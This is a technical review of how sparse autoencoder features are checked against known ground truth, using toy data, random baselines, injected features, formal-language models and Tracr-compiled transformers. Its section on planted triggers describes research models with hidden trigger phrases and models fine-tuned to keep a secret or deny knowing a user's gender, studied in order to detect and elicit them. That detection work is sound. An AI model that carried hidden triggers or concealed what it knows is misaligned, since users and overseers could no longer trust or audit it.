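Targeted probe perturbation is unrelated to true recovery at its standard setting of 10 latents. It also correlated better with MCC on features that the dictionaries were too narrow to include, which should have been a negative control.

Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable at 10 latents, but Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary, built from the planted directions and given their true activations, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. A plausible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for a single spurious feature, so removing ten deletes nine others, some of which the probe may need. A worse dictionary that spreads the feature over several latents would lose less. This would also fit the negative correlations when the test removes hundreds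 of latents. On other versions of the synthetic data, the correlation at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each version had only five trained autoencoders.

Sparse probing did best, but it stops distinguishing between dictionaries while their directions are still far from the planted ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder classified single features with more than 99% accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Those averages correspond to angles of about 56 and 38 degrees.

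Part of the reason is that sparse probing never uses the decoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. The probing score stayed about the same (0.857 against 0.858), as did the score for how well a language model could describe the latents. Scores fell sharply on tests that change activations through the decoder. On RAVEL, which measures whether a researcher can edit one fact about an entity without changing others, the score dropped from 0.70 to 0.29.

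Using 16 latents can also hide missed firings. If the latent for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short", the classifier can recover the answer by adding the latent for "short". A test with one latent can't compensate this way, so it is better for finding absorption. Even then, correlated latents can substitute for a missing one. In two versions of the synthetic data where features fired more often or varied more in strength, probing scores for features outside the dictionary had correlations of about 0.7 with MCC. Chanin attributes this to probes reading those features from correlated latents.

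### Scores from random components and random models

Another way to check a test is to give it an autoencoder that should fail. The baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, which had parts tied to random values, scored close to normal autoencoders on interpretability and editing, and also on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72). These headline figures don't all come from the same baseline, however. The full results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160 are less even:

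| | Normal | Decoder near its random start | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The probing figure comes from the version with a fixed decoder, and the editing figure comes from the version whose decoder could change a little. No single baseline matches the normal autoencoder on both. Fixing the decoder is also a weak challenge to the probing test, because the test uses only the encoder, which is fully trained in this version. Fixing the encoder is the fairer comparison, and it lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.64 (guessing would give 0.50).

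Across layers, models and designs, normal autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. Makelov and colleagues had found a clearer difference on the names task, where autoencoders with fixed random decoders were much worse at editing than normal ones trained on the same prompts, and only about as good as those trained on web text. Learning therefore does affect scores on these tests, but the differences are small enough that a good score is weak evidence of correct features.

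The second baseline scored the same on editing as a normal autoencoder, even though its decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such an autoencoder can hardly have learned the model's features. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature being that close to any of 73,728 random starting points is less than 1 in $10^{315}$.

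One reply is that a latent can learn much of a feature without leaving this range, since even one that starts at right angles to the feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Among so many latents, the closest would start at a cosine of about 0.09 and could reach 0.67. The remaining random part of its direction does little harm because it barely overlaps with any other feature in 2,304 dimensions. When the latent fires, it adds a substantial amount of the right feature and a little noise to everything else.

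The measurements support this reply. Letting the decoder's directions move up to 37 degrees from random starting points, instead of fixing them at the same kind of random directions, closes 84% of the gap in explained variance and the whole gap in editing. So the baseline's success doesn't show that learned directions are unnecessary. The probability calculation is correct, but it concerns whether a latent can come very close to a feature, which a useful edit evidently doesn't require.

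The same argument weakens editing as a test of direction, though. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment while keeping each latent's cosine with its starting direction at 0.95 or above. Under that limit, a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with it. The editing score was still 0.68. If latents that point 50 to 70 degrees away from a feature can score nearly as well as normal ones, a RAVEL score can't be used to confirm that a latent's direction is right, or to detect a 15-degree tilt from hedging.

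*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* used transformers with random weights as a further control and reported quality scores similar to those for trained transformers. Korznikov and colleagues list this as evidence that autoencoders find spurious features. The latents may instead be accurate descriptions of the text. A random transformer still receives a different vector for each word, so its activations contain real structure that it never learned.

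This control shows which concept labels are informative. A probe might recognise sports news from a random model's activations, because they still reflect which words a text contains. But it should not be able to identify the first letter of words it hasn't seen before, since random word vectors contain no information about spelling. The first-letter probes passed such a test on held-out words, which makes them a better substitute for ground truth than many topic labels.

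### Which failures labels can test

Labels are most useful for finding missed firings. A researcher picks the latent that best matches a concept and lists the inputs labelled with that concept on which the latent stays off. This doesn't require estimating the feature's direction, and correlations between features don't distort the list. Finding the cause requires checking the other latents on those inputs. If another latent fires and writes the missing direction, absorption is likely. Otherwise, the limit on active latents may have excluded the right one, or the model may not represent the concept on those inputs.

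Testing for conjunction latents requires labels for two concepts and examples of all four combinations. Suppose a latent fires only when A and B occur together, and B accompanies A 20% of the time. With labels for A alone, the latent looks like a precise detector for A that misses 80% of cases. Examples of all four combinations show that it never fires for A without B. The interaction contrast can then indicate whether the model has a separate feature for the combination. Natural text may contain few examples of one combination, but researchers can generate them, as Makelov and colleagues did with names and positions.

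Directions are the hardest to test. Suppose doctors in the training text are mostly men, and a researcher suspects that the latent for doctors contains part of the feature for men. If the researcher uses a labelled set with equal numbers of male and female doctors, and of men and women in other jobs, differences in mean activation estimate each direction without bias from the other. If the latent differs from the doctor direction by a positive amount of the male direction, this is evidence of mixing. If hedging is the cause, that amount should also shrink in a wider dictionary. However, the features that a narrow dictionary mixes into its latents often have no latent of their own, and a researcher can balance only the concepts that someone has thought to label.

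## Synthetic features injected into a language model

An experimenter can inject a synthetic feature by adding a vector of known direction to some of a language model's stored activations, then training an autoencoder on the altered set. The experimenter knows the feature's exact direction, which a probe could only estimate, as well as its strength and which activations contain it. Unlike a feature in toy data, the injected feature is mixed with real activations, though the natural features in them remain unknown.

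In planted training, researchers change the text a language model is trained on instead of its activations. The text follows a known rule or contains a known trigger, so the model has to form its own representation of that rule or trigger and use it in later layers.

No published study seems to have used either method to test for conjunction latents or distorted directions, and almost none use injection for any purpose. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, discusses three sources of known answers: artificial activations, board-game models and tasks built from templates. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and treat a known dictionary as something only synthetic studies have, as does Chanin. Injection would be a partial exception, since the experimenter knows the injected features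 but not the natural ones.

The toy runs in which Bolik and colleagues used directions from a Gemma dictionary come closest to injection. The directions had 640 dimensions, and the team kept only a set with pairwise cosines below 0.2, which removed any closely related ones. The features fired independently on 20% of inputs and were not added to natural activations. Injection instead adds artificial directions to natural activations.

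### A worked injection design

The following design is an illustration, not a published experiment. Take activations for 500 million tokens from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 dimensions. Draw a random direction $u$, then another random direction $v$ at right angles to it. Let $R$ be the typical distance between an activation and the average activation. Each altered activation is

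$$x' = x + 0.2R\,(a\,u + b\,v)$$

where $a$ is 1 when $u$ fires and 0 otherwise, and $b$ does the same for $v$. A random draw that ignores the text sets $a$ and $b$. Feature $u$ always fires on 1% of tokens and $v$ on 0.2%, but how often they fire together depends on the condition:

| Condition | Both | Only $u$ | Only $v$ | Tilt of $u$'s latent if $v$ has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | 1% | 0.2% | −0.1° |
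| Independent | 0.002% | 0.998% | 0.198% | 0° |
| Correlated | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 5.7° |
| Parent and child | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 11.3° |

The last column follows from minimizing squared error. If a latent fires with constant strength exactly when $u$ is present, its best decoder direction is the same as the direction of the difference-in-means probe in the previous section. That direction is $u$ plus a multiple of $v$, where the multiple is how often $v$ fires with $u$ minus how often it fires without $u$. An encoder that also responds to $v$ would tilt the latent somewhat further.

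The first row qualifies the earlier suggestion that negative mixing could be common in language models. When two features never occur together, the negative part can't be much larger than the missing feature's frequency. A missing feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens therefore produces a tilt too small to matter. One that fires on 20% could produce a tilt of more than 11 degrees, but such a common feature is unlikely to lack a latent.

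Suppose we then train a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents and an average of 100 active per token. The injected features are easy to read because their strength is nearly ten times the amount by which natural activations typically vary along a random direction, which is about $R/48$. If a latent for $u$ often fails to fire, noise is unlikely to be the reason.

Recovery is easy to detect as well. A random direction's best match among 32,768 random latents has a cosine of about 0.09. A trained dictionary shouldn't exceed this chance level if the injection had no effect, because $u$ was drawn without regard to the latents. But beating chance is a weak standard. The baseline of Korznikov and colleagues that stayed near its random starting point could reach about 0.67, and a latent along the normalised sum $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ has a cosine of 0.71 with both features. The experimenter therefore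 has to check both cosines and the firing record:

| Outcome | Latents near | What fires when both features are present |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recovery | $u$ and $v$ | Both latents |
| Conjunction latent | $u$, $v$ and their sum | Only the latent for the sum |
| Absorption | $u$ and a mixture of $v$ with $u$ | Only the mixture |
| Hedging | $u$, tilted towards $v$ | The tilted latent |

Only the correlated and independent conditions can separate a conjunction latent from absorption, because in the parent-and-child condition $v$ is present exactly when both features are. In the other two conditions, a latent near the sum that fires only for the pair is spurious by construction, since the experimenter added nothing extra when both features fired. For a natural pair of concepts, researchers would need the interaction contrast to argue this.

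How often the features fire affects which failure the experiment can find. If the autoencoder explains 85% of the variance, each of its 32,768 latents accounts for 0.0026% on average. Feature $u$ contributes 0.04% and $v$ contributes 0.008%, so both should get latents, and the parent-and-child condition tests for absorption. If both features fire a tenth as often, $v$ contributes 0.0008% and will probably have no latent. The experimenter can then look for hedging and check whether $u$'s latent aligns more closely with $u$ in a wider dictionary that represents $v$.

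Conjunction latents should need higher frequencies. A latent for the pair frees one activation each time both features occur. If an activation and a latent are each worth their average contribution to the reconstruction, the extra latent pays for itself when

$$P(\text{both}) > \frac{100}{32{,}768} \approx 0.3\%$$

This threshold is also how often an average latent fires. The correlated pair occurs on 0.1% of tokens, which is below the threshold, but it would pass if all frequencies were ten times higher. The last latent and the last activation contribute less than the average ones, so these numbers are only starting points for a sweep. The rule still predicts that conjunction latents become more likely as the dictionary widens or L0 falls.

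One pair would measure small tilts noisily, since a latent's accidental component along $v$ could be about 0.02, or 1.2 degrees. Averaging over 50 pairs with different random directions would reduce this error to less than 0.2 degrees. Together, those pairs would add fewer than one active feature per token, so they shouldn't change the background much.

### What injection cannot show

The language model's later layers never process the altered activations, so nothing in the model uses $u$. Adding $u$ while the model runs wouldn't solve this, because the model wasn't trained to use $u$. In the first-letter study, removing a latent changed the model's answer, but here no answer depends on the feature. An experimenter could show that a latent has the wrong direction without learning whether the error would mislead someone trying to edit the model.

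The injected features are also unrelated to the natural ones. A random direction overlaps only slightly with each natural feature, whereas related features in a language model may have similar directions. Because the injected features fire at random, they also have no connection to the text. A larger set of injected features could use the correlated firing process from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, but their firing would still be correlated only with one another.

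An experimenter could correlate $u$ with French by adding it to half of all tokens in French documents. A latent for French might then pick up some of $u$, which would be measurable even though nobody knows Gemma's own direction for French. The correlation must be partial because if $u$ fired on every French token and nowhere else, it could not be separated from the natural feature, and the autoencoder could reasonably learn one latent for their sum.

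Finally, the experimenter chooses the strength of the injected features. At $0.2R$ a feature is easy to read, but at $0.02R$ it is about as large as the natural variation along its direction. Keeping the strength constant also favours conjunction latents, because Till's exact solution depends on constant strength. Sweeping over strengths would show at which strengths the autoencoder fails, but not how strong Gemma's own features are. Likewise, varying the firing table would not show how often Gemma's own features occur together.

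### Models trained on formal languages and games

When a feature is planted through training, using it helps the model predict its training data. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions, and a simple fragment of English grammar. The transformers had two blocks and 128-dimensional activations, and more than 99% of the strings they generated were valid. The paper then trained autoencoders on the output of the first block.

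TopK autoencoders learned latents that tracked variables in the grammars. One fired exactly when an arithmetic expression needed one more part to be complete, and others fired for each part of speech. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty consistently failed to produce interpretable latents. Other settings also affected the results. When a TopK reconstruction replaced the real activation, the English model produced valid sentences 92% of the time without normalisation, but 0.4% of the time with both inputs and reconstructions normalised.

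Because the team knew the grammars, they could predict what editing each latent should do. They set the "one more part" latent to its maximum, to zero and to the negative of its maximum on expressions that needed one, two, four or eight more parts. The model still generated the required number of parts in every example. Editing the adjective latent had essentially no visible effect, although only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar. The latent's direction may differ from the one the next block uses, or that block may recompute the information from earlier words. Because the true direction is unknown, the failed edits don't show which explanation is right.

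Menon and colleagues then added a training term that rewards latents whose edits change the output predictably. Editing the adjective latent now had the expected effect, but the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the edit noticeably shifted the output. With this term, they found latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, the parts of speech that, in their grammar, determine what may come next regardless of position. The added term therefore favours features with a simple effect on the output and may miss others that the model uses. In further formal-language experiments, *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) scored latents by F1 against parts of speech, which again tests when a latent fires rather than whether its direction is correct.

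The board-game models described earlier also have planted structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives results for the chess model of Karvonen, Wright and colleagues. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 on how well single latents classify facts about the board, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a random transformer. The dictionaries had found some of what the model learned, but much less than a linear classifier could read. An early-layer dictionary scored 0.52 on rebuilding the whole board, but nearly all of that came from pieces still on their starting squares, and the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded them.

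Knowing the rule that generated the training data isn't enough to determine what form the model's representation will take. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a small transformer on data from five independent hidden processes. It then grouped autoencoder latents and looked for geometric shapes, such as triangles, in which positions correspond to the model's beliefs about a hidden state. It recovered all five processes, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61 on new data. Because the recovered units were groups of latents, a score that matched one latent with one planted direction would have been the wrong test. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained transformers on known random transitions between states and found that adding a sparse autoencoder did not improve recovery of the transitions.

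### Triggers and secrets planted in language models

Researchers can also study planted behaviour in models of ordinary text. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose pretraining data contained harmless triggers. After the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", a Gaperon model continues an English prompt in French. Another three-word phrase switches it to German. They trained autoencoders on the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions, then searched for latents that fired on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text.

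Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the autoencoders' training data in the normal condition and 1% in the enriched one. At layer 15 of the larger model, enrichment raised the median F1 for detecting the French trigger from 0.32 to 1.00 across the JumpReLU runs. At layer 26, the best F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.87. The language model was the same in both conditions, so these differences come from the autoencoders and their data. A language model can use a feature that most autoencoders lack a good latent for because the feature is rare in their training text.

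A latent could detect the trigger well without controlling the model's output. In an autoencoder trained on attention outputs, one latent detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0, but amplifying it produced French on only 1% of new prompts, and removing the selected latents had no effect. In another autoencoder, trained on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to), amplifying a latent produced French on 89% of prompts, and removing the selected latents lowered the French rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

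A latent's ability to produce the planted behaviour didn't show that it matched the trigger's direction. Autoencoders trained on text without triggers still had one latent that could switch 91% of prompts into French and another that could switch 93% into German. These latents presumably represent the output language, which the trigger normally activates. A researcher who checked only whether they produced the planted behaviour could mistake them for the trigger feature.

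The experimenters planted two triggers, but the model may not have formed two separate features. In 13 of 27 eligible layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, at least one latent detected both triggers with an F1 of 0.8 or more. No layer of the smaller model had such a latent. Antoun and colleagues interpret this as the larger model reusing one component for both triggers. The autoencoder might instead have merged two separate features, and the F1 scores can't rule this out because the negative examples for each trigger did not include the other. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which directions the model itself uses to represent the triggers. Researchers could estimate each direction by comparing activations with and without the trigger, but the difference would also include any other effects of the trigger's three unusual words.

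Experiments on models fine-tuned to keep secrets test the dictionary less directly. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, and found the word with the help of autoencoders. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used three families of such models, including one that acts as if the user is female but denies knowing it. Autoencoders helped an automated auditor guess the secrets, though less than prompting techniques that supply the start of the model's reply. A correct guess requires only a useful clue, so it is weak evidence that a latent has the right direction.

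Some studies also use an autoencoder that never trained on the modified model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) ran clean and modified models on the same triggered prompts and used existing public autoencoders to find the latents that changed most. If fine-tuning creates a new direction, these autoencoders can only express it through old latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. The lack of a latent for the planted feature would therefore not show that an autoencoder trained on the modified model would fail to learn it.

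Planting behaviours during training could test for conjunction latents more directly. Researchers could train two small models on triggers A and B, which often appear together and are each linked to their own behaviour. In one model, the pair would produce both behaviours. In the other, it would produce a third behaviour that neither trigger causes alone, so only this model would need a separate feature for the pair. If autoencoders learned a latent for the pair equally often in both models, the sparsity penalty would be a likely cause. Researchers would still have to measure the interaction contrast, because a model may represent combinations it doesn't need, as the XOR results for LLaMA suggested.

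### Synthetic decoys for latents

Synthetic data can also serve as decoys that a good method should reject. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a statistical technique called Model-X knockoffs to latents. Testing thousands of latents against a label, such as whether a film review is positive, will turn up some that match by chance. The technique limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents with no real association with the label.

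Each latent gets a decoy that mimics its correlations with the other latents but is generated without using the labels. A classifier then trains on latents and decoys together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its decoy, the score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A latent that adds no information about the label is interchangeable with its decoy, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance. For a target rate $q$, the method uses the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

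$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in one layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents could have scored −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar's method limits false positives but not misses, so it can support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment, but not the conclusion that the rest carry none. The scores were positive for 332 latents and not for the other 180. If uninformative latents split evenly between the two groups, they account for at most about 180 of the positive scores, so at least about 150 latents carry some signal. The limit on false positives is also approximate, because the decoys and the latents aren't fully interchangeable. The decoys follow a Gaussian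 distribution, while a latent's activations are never negative and often exactly zero. The results come from a single random seed. Injected features that fire at random could be used to check the error rate, because their latents are known to have no association with sentiment.

Even with a perfect guarantee, a selected latent could have the wrong direction, because the method doesn't use the decoder. Shuffling all the decoder directions would leave the list of 129 latents unchanged. A hedged latent can fire at exactly the right times while pointing 17 degrees away from its feature, and it would be as likely to be selected as a correct one. A conjunction latent might be selected because of its defect. If the label is A, and the latent for A doesn't fire when B is also present, the latent for the pair supplies information about A that no other latent does. Enkhbayar also notes that an association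 with the label doesn't establish that the model uses the latent.

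## Compiled and semi-synthetic transformers

When researchers plant a rule or a trigger through training, they know what the model learned to do but not which directions it uses to do it. With a compiler, they know the directions too, because it calculates a transformer's weights directly from a program, without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler for programs in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. Each RASP variable has one value per token. An elementwise operation computes a new variable from values at the same token, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation averages a variable over selected tokens, as an attention head does.

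### One program, dimension by dimension

The main example in *Tracr* is a program that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first determines how the operations depend on each other and what values each variable can take. It then builds an MLP or an attention head for each operation and assigns them to layers. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable. A categorical variable gets one dimension per value, and a numerical variable gets a single dimension, with its value as the coordinate.

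The compiled model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the inputs, such as the letter, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "xacx", three of the dimensions end up with these values:

| Dimension | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first MLP reads `tokens:x` and writes `is_x`. The second attention layer reads `is_x`, averages it over the current and earlier letters, and writes `frac_prevs`. An experimenter therefore knows each feature's direction, its value on every input, and which part of the model reads it. If a latent represents `is_x`, removing it should bring `frac_prevs` to zero.

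Knowing a compiled model's features doesn't make them all recoverable. After the first MLP, `tokens:x` and `is_x` are active on exactly the same inputs, so a single latent along their sum reconstructs both at a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents. That latent would be scored as an error, although the activations at that layer don't distinguish the two features. They count as separate only because different parts of the model read them. Compiled programs contain many such dependencies, since each variable is a fixed function of earlier ones and Tracr keeps them all in the residual stream.

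The model also produces only 16 distinct activations at that layer for four-letter inputs made of a, b, c and x, not counting the start marker. A dictionary with 16 latents could assign one to each activation, which is the degenerate solution that Gao and colleagues described for infinitely wide autoencoders.

### InterpBench fixes locations but not directions

Most compiled weights are zero, which makes them very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow known circuits. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The other follows a simplified version of the circuit for the names task that Makelov and colleagues studied.

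The training relies on interchange interventions. For the program above, one such intervention runs the new transformer on "xacx" but replaces the output of the MLP responsible for `is_x` with its output on "aaaa". Under the program, `frac_prevs` should then be 0 at every letter, and training penalises the transformer for any other answer. Earlier work used only this penalty, which left the model free to do part of the computation in heads and MLPs outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for any change in the output when they swap one of those heads or MLPs. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right answer on every validation example.

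The resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained model, but the circuits may not be exact. When the researchers replaced a part's output with its average, the answer changed only if the part was in the circuit. When they set outputs to zero instead, some parts outside the circuit also affected the answer. They note this could mean the circuits are "not entirely true", or that setting outputs to zero is an unreliable test.

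For each variable, an experimenter knows which head or MLP computes it and how the model's answer changes when its value changes. The experimenter still doesn't know which direction encodes the variable, because a swap replaces the component's whole output vector at once. If a variable can be red, green or blue, for example, the model could store the colours along three separate directions, as three lengths along one direction, or as the corners of a triangle in a plane. Every swap would give the expected result in all three cases. The vector may also carry information that no later component uses.

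An experimenter could estimate the directions by averaging activations for each value, as Makelov and colleagues did for names, but this method has the same problems as probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call InterpBench "not directly applicable" to sparse autoencoders, and Garriga-Alonso helped create both benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues, who created InterpBench, left autoencoders out because a model that performs one task has too few features to need superposition. They suggested training models to match circuits at the level of subspaces and putting many circuits in one model.

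Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried the second suggestion in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*. They trained transformers in which several hand-designed circuits, such as two that check brackets, share one MLP. They also swapped random subsets of the unused parts, since a model might otherwise learn to rely on one spare part whenever another is disrupted. They hoped sharing would make single neurons respond to unrelated things, but did not have time to check. They left tests of sparse autoencoders to future work.

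### Autoencoders on models with known mechanisms

No published study seems to have trained autoencoders on compiled or semi-synthetic transformers and compared the decoder directions with the known ones. In a looser test, O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, examined whether autoencoders can find which attention heads belong to a known circuit. They trained a small autoencoder on head outputs from about ten examples, half of which required the circuit. For each head and example, they kept only the most active latent, then counted the latents that appeared solely on examples requiring the circuit. On three tasks with well-studied circuits, including the names task, this method had a higher AUC than three existing methods in all but one comparison.

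That score measures whether a head behaves differently when the circuit is needed. A latent that blends two variables would work just as well as a clean one, as long as it appears only on the right examples. A spurious conjunction latent could even help, since it is more specific than the latents for its parts.

Two papers from 2026 studied small transformers whose mechanisms researchers worked out after training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026), the transformer copies a pair of tokens in order. It represents the order by making one token's feature stronger than the other's, with no separate feature for the order. The autoencoders learned latents whose activation values, and not only whether they fired, corresponded to different orderings. F1 ignores those values, so it could not properly score such a latent or a latent for `frac_prevs`.

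The transformer in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) answers questions about facts such as where Bob lives. Its first layer labels each fact with an "address" that combines the person and the relation. A sum of one part for the person and one for the relation explained 99.8% of the variance in these addresses, and linear probes identified the exact combination with 100% accuracy. A probe can do this by scoring each person and each relation separately and picking the pair with the highest total. Being able to decode a combination is therefore not evidence that the model has a separate feature for it.

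### Two programs that differ in one variable

Compiled models are best suited to testing for conjunction latents, because the experimenter decides whether the model has a variable for the combination. The following test is an illustration, not a published experiment. Let A mean that an x has occurred so far, and B that a y has. Both programs answer the same question, whether there has been an x but no y:

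- Program 1 computes `both = A and B`, then answers `A and not both`.
- Program 2 answers `A and not B`.

The two programs give the same answer on every input. Just before the last MLP writes that answer, program 1's residual stream contains A, B and `both`, while program 2's contains only A and B. A latent that fires only when both letters have occurred may be correct in program 1 but must be spurious in program 2.

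Tracr gives "true" and "false" a dimension each, but once the decoder bias accounts for the false values, each variable amounts to a single direction from false to true. The possible outcomes are then:

| Program | Direction of the latent for the pair | Cosine with A, B and `both` | Verdict | Answer after removing it when both letters are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `both` | 0, 0, 1 | Correct | Changes from no to yes |
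| 1 | A + B + `both` | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | Merged | Stays no |
| 2 | A + B | 0.71, 0.71 (no `both`) | Spurious | Stays no |

All three latents fire on the same inputs, so F1 can't distinguish them, but their decoder directions can. The last column adds a causal check, which isn't possible with injected features. In program 1, removing a clean latent for `both` leaves A true and changes the answer. Removing the merged latent deletes A as well as `both`, so the answer stays the same even though the latent contains the variable that determines it.

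The experimenter also controls how often the letters occur. With 50 equally likely letters and sequences of ten, x has appeared at or before about 10% of positions, and both x and y have appeared at or before about 1.2%. Both letters cannot have appeared by the first position, and they are more likely to have appeared by later ones, so even program 2 has a nonzero interaction contrast along the position dimensions. The programs share this effect, and the difference between their contrasts is exactly the direction of `both`.

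Two details of the Tracr compiler could spoil the comparison. Tracr merges some consecutive elementwise operations, so the experimenter has to check that the compiled model still has dimensions for `both`. Also, when an MLP combines two categorical variables, its hidden layer encodes every pair of values. The test uses the residual stream because an autoencoder trained on that hidden layer would find a real neuron for the pair even in program 2.

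The result would show how much a conjunction latent reveals about a model. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares of training runs that produce a latent for the pair in programs 1 and 2. If a model was equally likely to have the variable or not, finding such a latent changes the probability that it does to

$$\frac{r_1}{r_1 + r_2}$$

This is only 60% with rates of 90% and 60%, but 90% with rates of 90% and 10%. The rates for a language model could be quite different, but a high $r_2$ across many frequencies and dictionary widths would be a good reason to distrust its conjunction latents.

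A and B always have the same strength when true, and Till's argument for conjunction latents works exactly under that condition. Compiled models therefore probably exaggerate $r_2$, so a low rate would be more informative than a high one.

Researchers could train InterpBench-style versions of both programs to get more natural weights, but they would be less certain about program 2. Its circuit has no part for the pair, but the part that computes B could still write a slightly different vector when A is true. The swaps would not reveal this difference if it didn't affect the answer. Researchers would therefore have to measure the interaction contrast in the trained model before calling a latent spurious.

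### Compression adds superposition and can change the variables

The 14-dimensional model has no superposition at all. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating a compiled model's axes so that its variables no longer line up with individual dimensions, but this would make little difference to an autoencoder, whose loss depends only on lengths and angles. To create overlap, they trained a matrix $W$ that squeezes the $D$ original dimensions into $d$ smaller ones, while all other weights stayed fixed. Variable $i$ then has the direction $w_i$, the $i$th row of $W$. If its value is $h_i$, a layer that reads it receives

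$$\|w_i\|^2 h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, h_j$$

The second term is interference. Training rewards the compressed model for giving the right answer and for matching the original output of every layer.

The x-counting model still worked in six dimensions. In an eight-dimensional version, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept separate dimensions, although `tokens:x` and `is_x` shared some space. The position features overlapped. The features for the letters a, b and c, which the program never uses, disappeared. Anyone scoring recovery would have to leave those three out, since an autoencoder can't recover features the model no longer stores.

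Compression changed a program that sorts numbers more. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each number's target position. The compiled model has one dimension per position, whereas the compressed model seems to store the position as a single number. An autoencoder that learned one graded latent for position would match the compressed model but fail a test based on the program.

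For the paired programs, this means checking every layer's output before trusting the labels. $W$ is linear, so it can't by itself create a direction for the pair in program 2. Interference could still alter what later layers write when A and B are both true, and the interaction contrast would show this.

### Reaching the size of a language-model dictionary

Even at six dimensions, the x-counting model has at most 2.3 features per dimension, compared with 21 in SynthSAEBench. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so to match a dictionary of 32,768 latents with one feature each, a compiled model would need about 14 features per dimension. Without compression, a compiled model with that many features would also be far too wide. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a construction for programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP, that uses about two dimensions per variable, so 32,768 variables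 would need a width of about 65,000. The paper notes that nearly orthogonal directions might need fewer dimensions.

Compiled transformers also need someone to write their programs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which still compiles its models with Tracr's procedure, lists two public collections, one of 121 programs and one of 86. Because InterpBench took 59 of its programs from another benchmark, the two collections contain only roughly 150 distinct programs. Even with 20 features each, these would supply only 3,000 features. Language models could write more programs, as GPT-4 did for both collections. Another possible source is *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates trained transformers into RASP-like programs.

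To reproduce the statistics of language, thousands of programs placed in one model would have to share inputs and variables, as the tasks in a language model do. If the programs are unrelated and only one runs at a time, features from different programs never occur together, and the correlations that produce hedging and conjunction latents exist only within each program.

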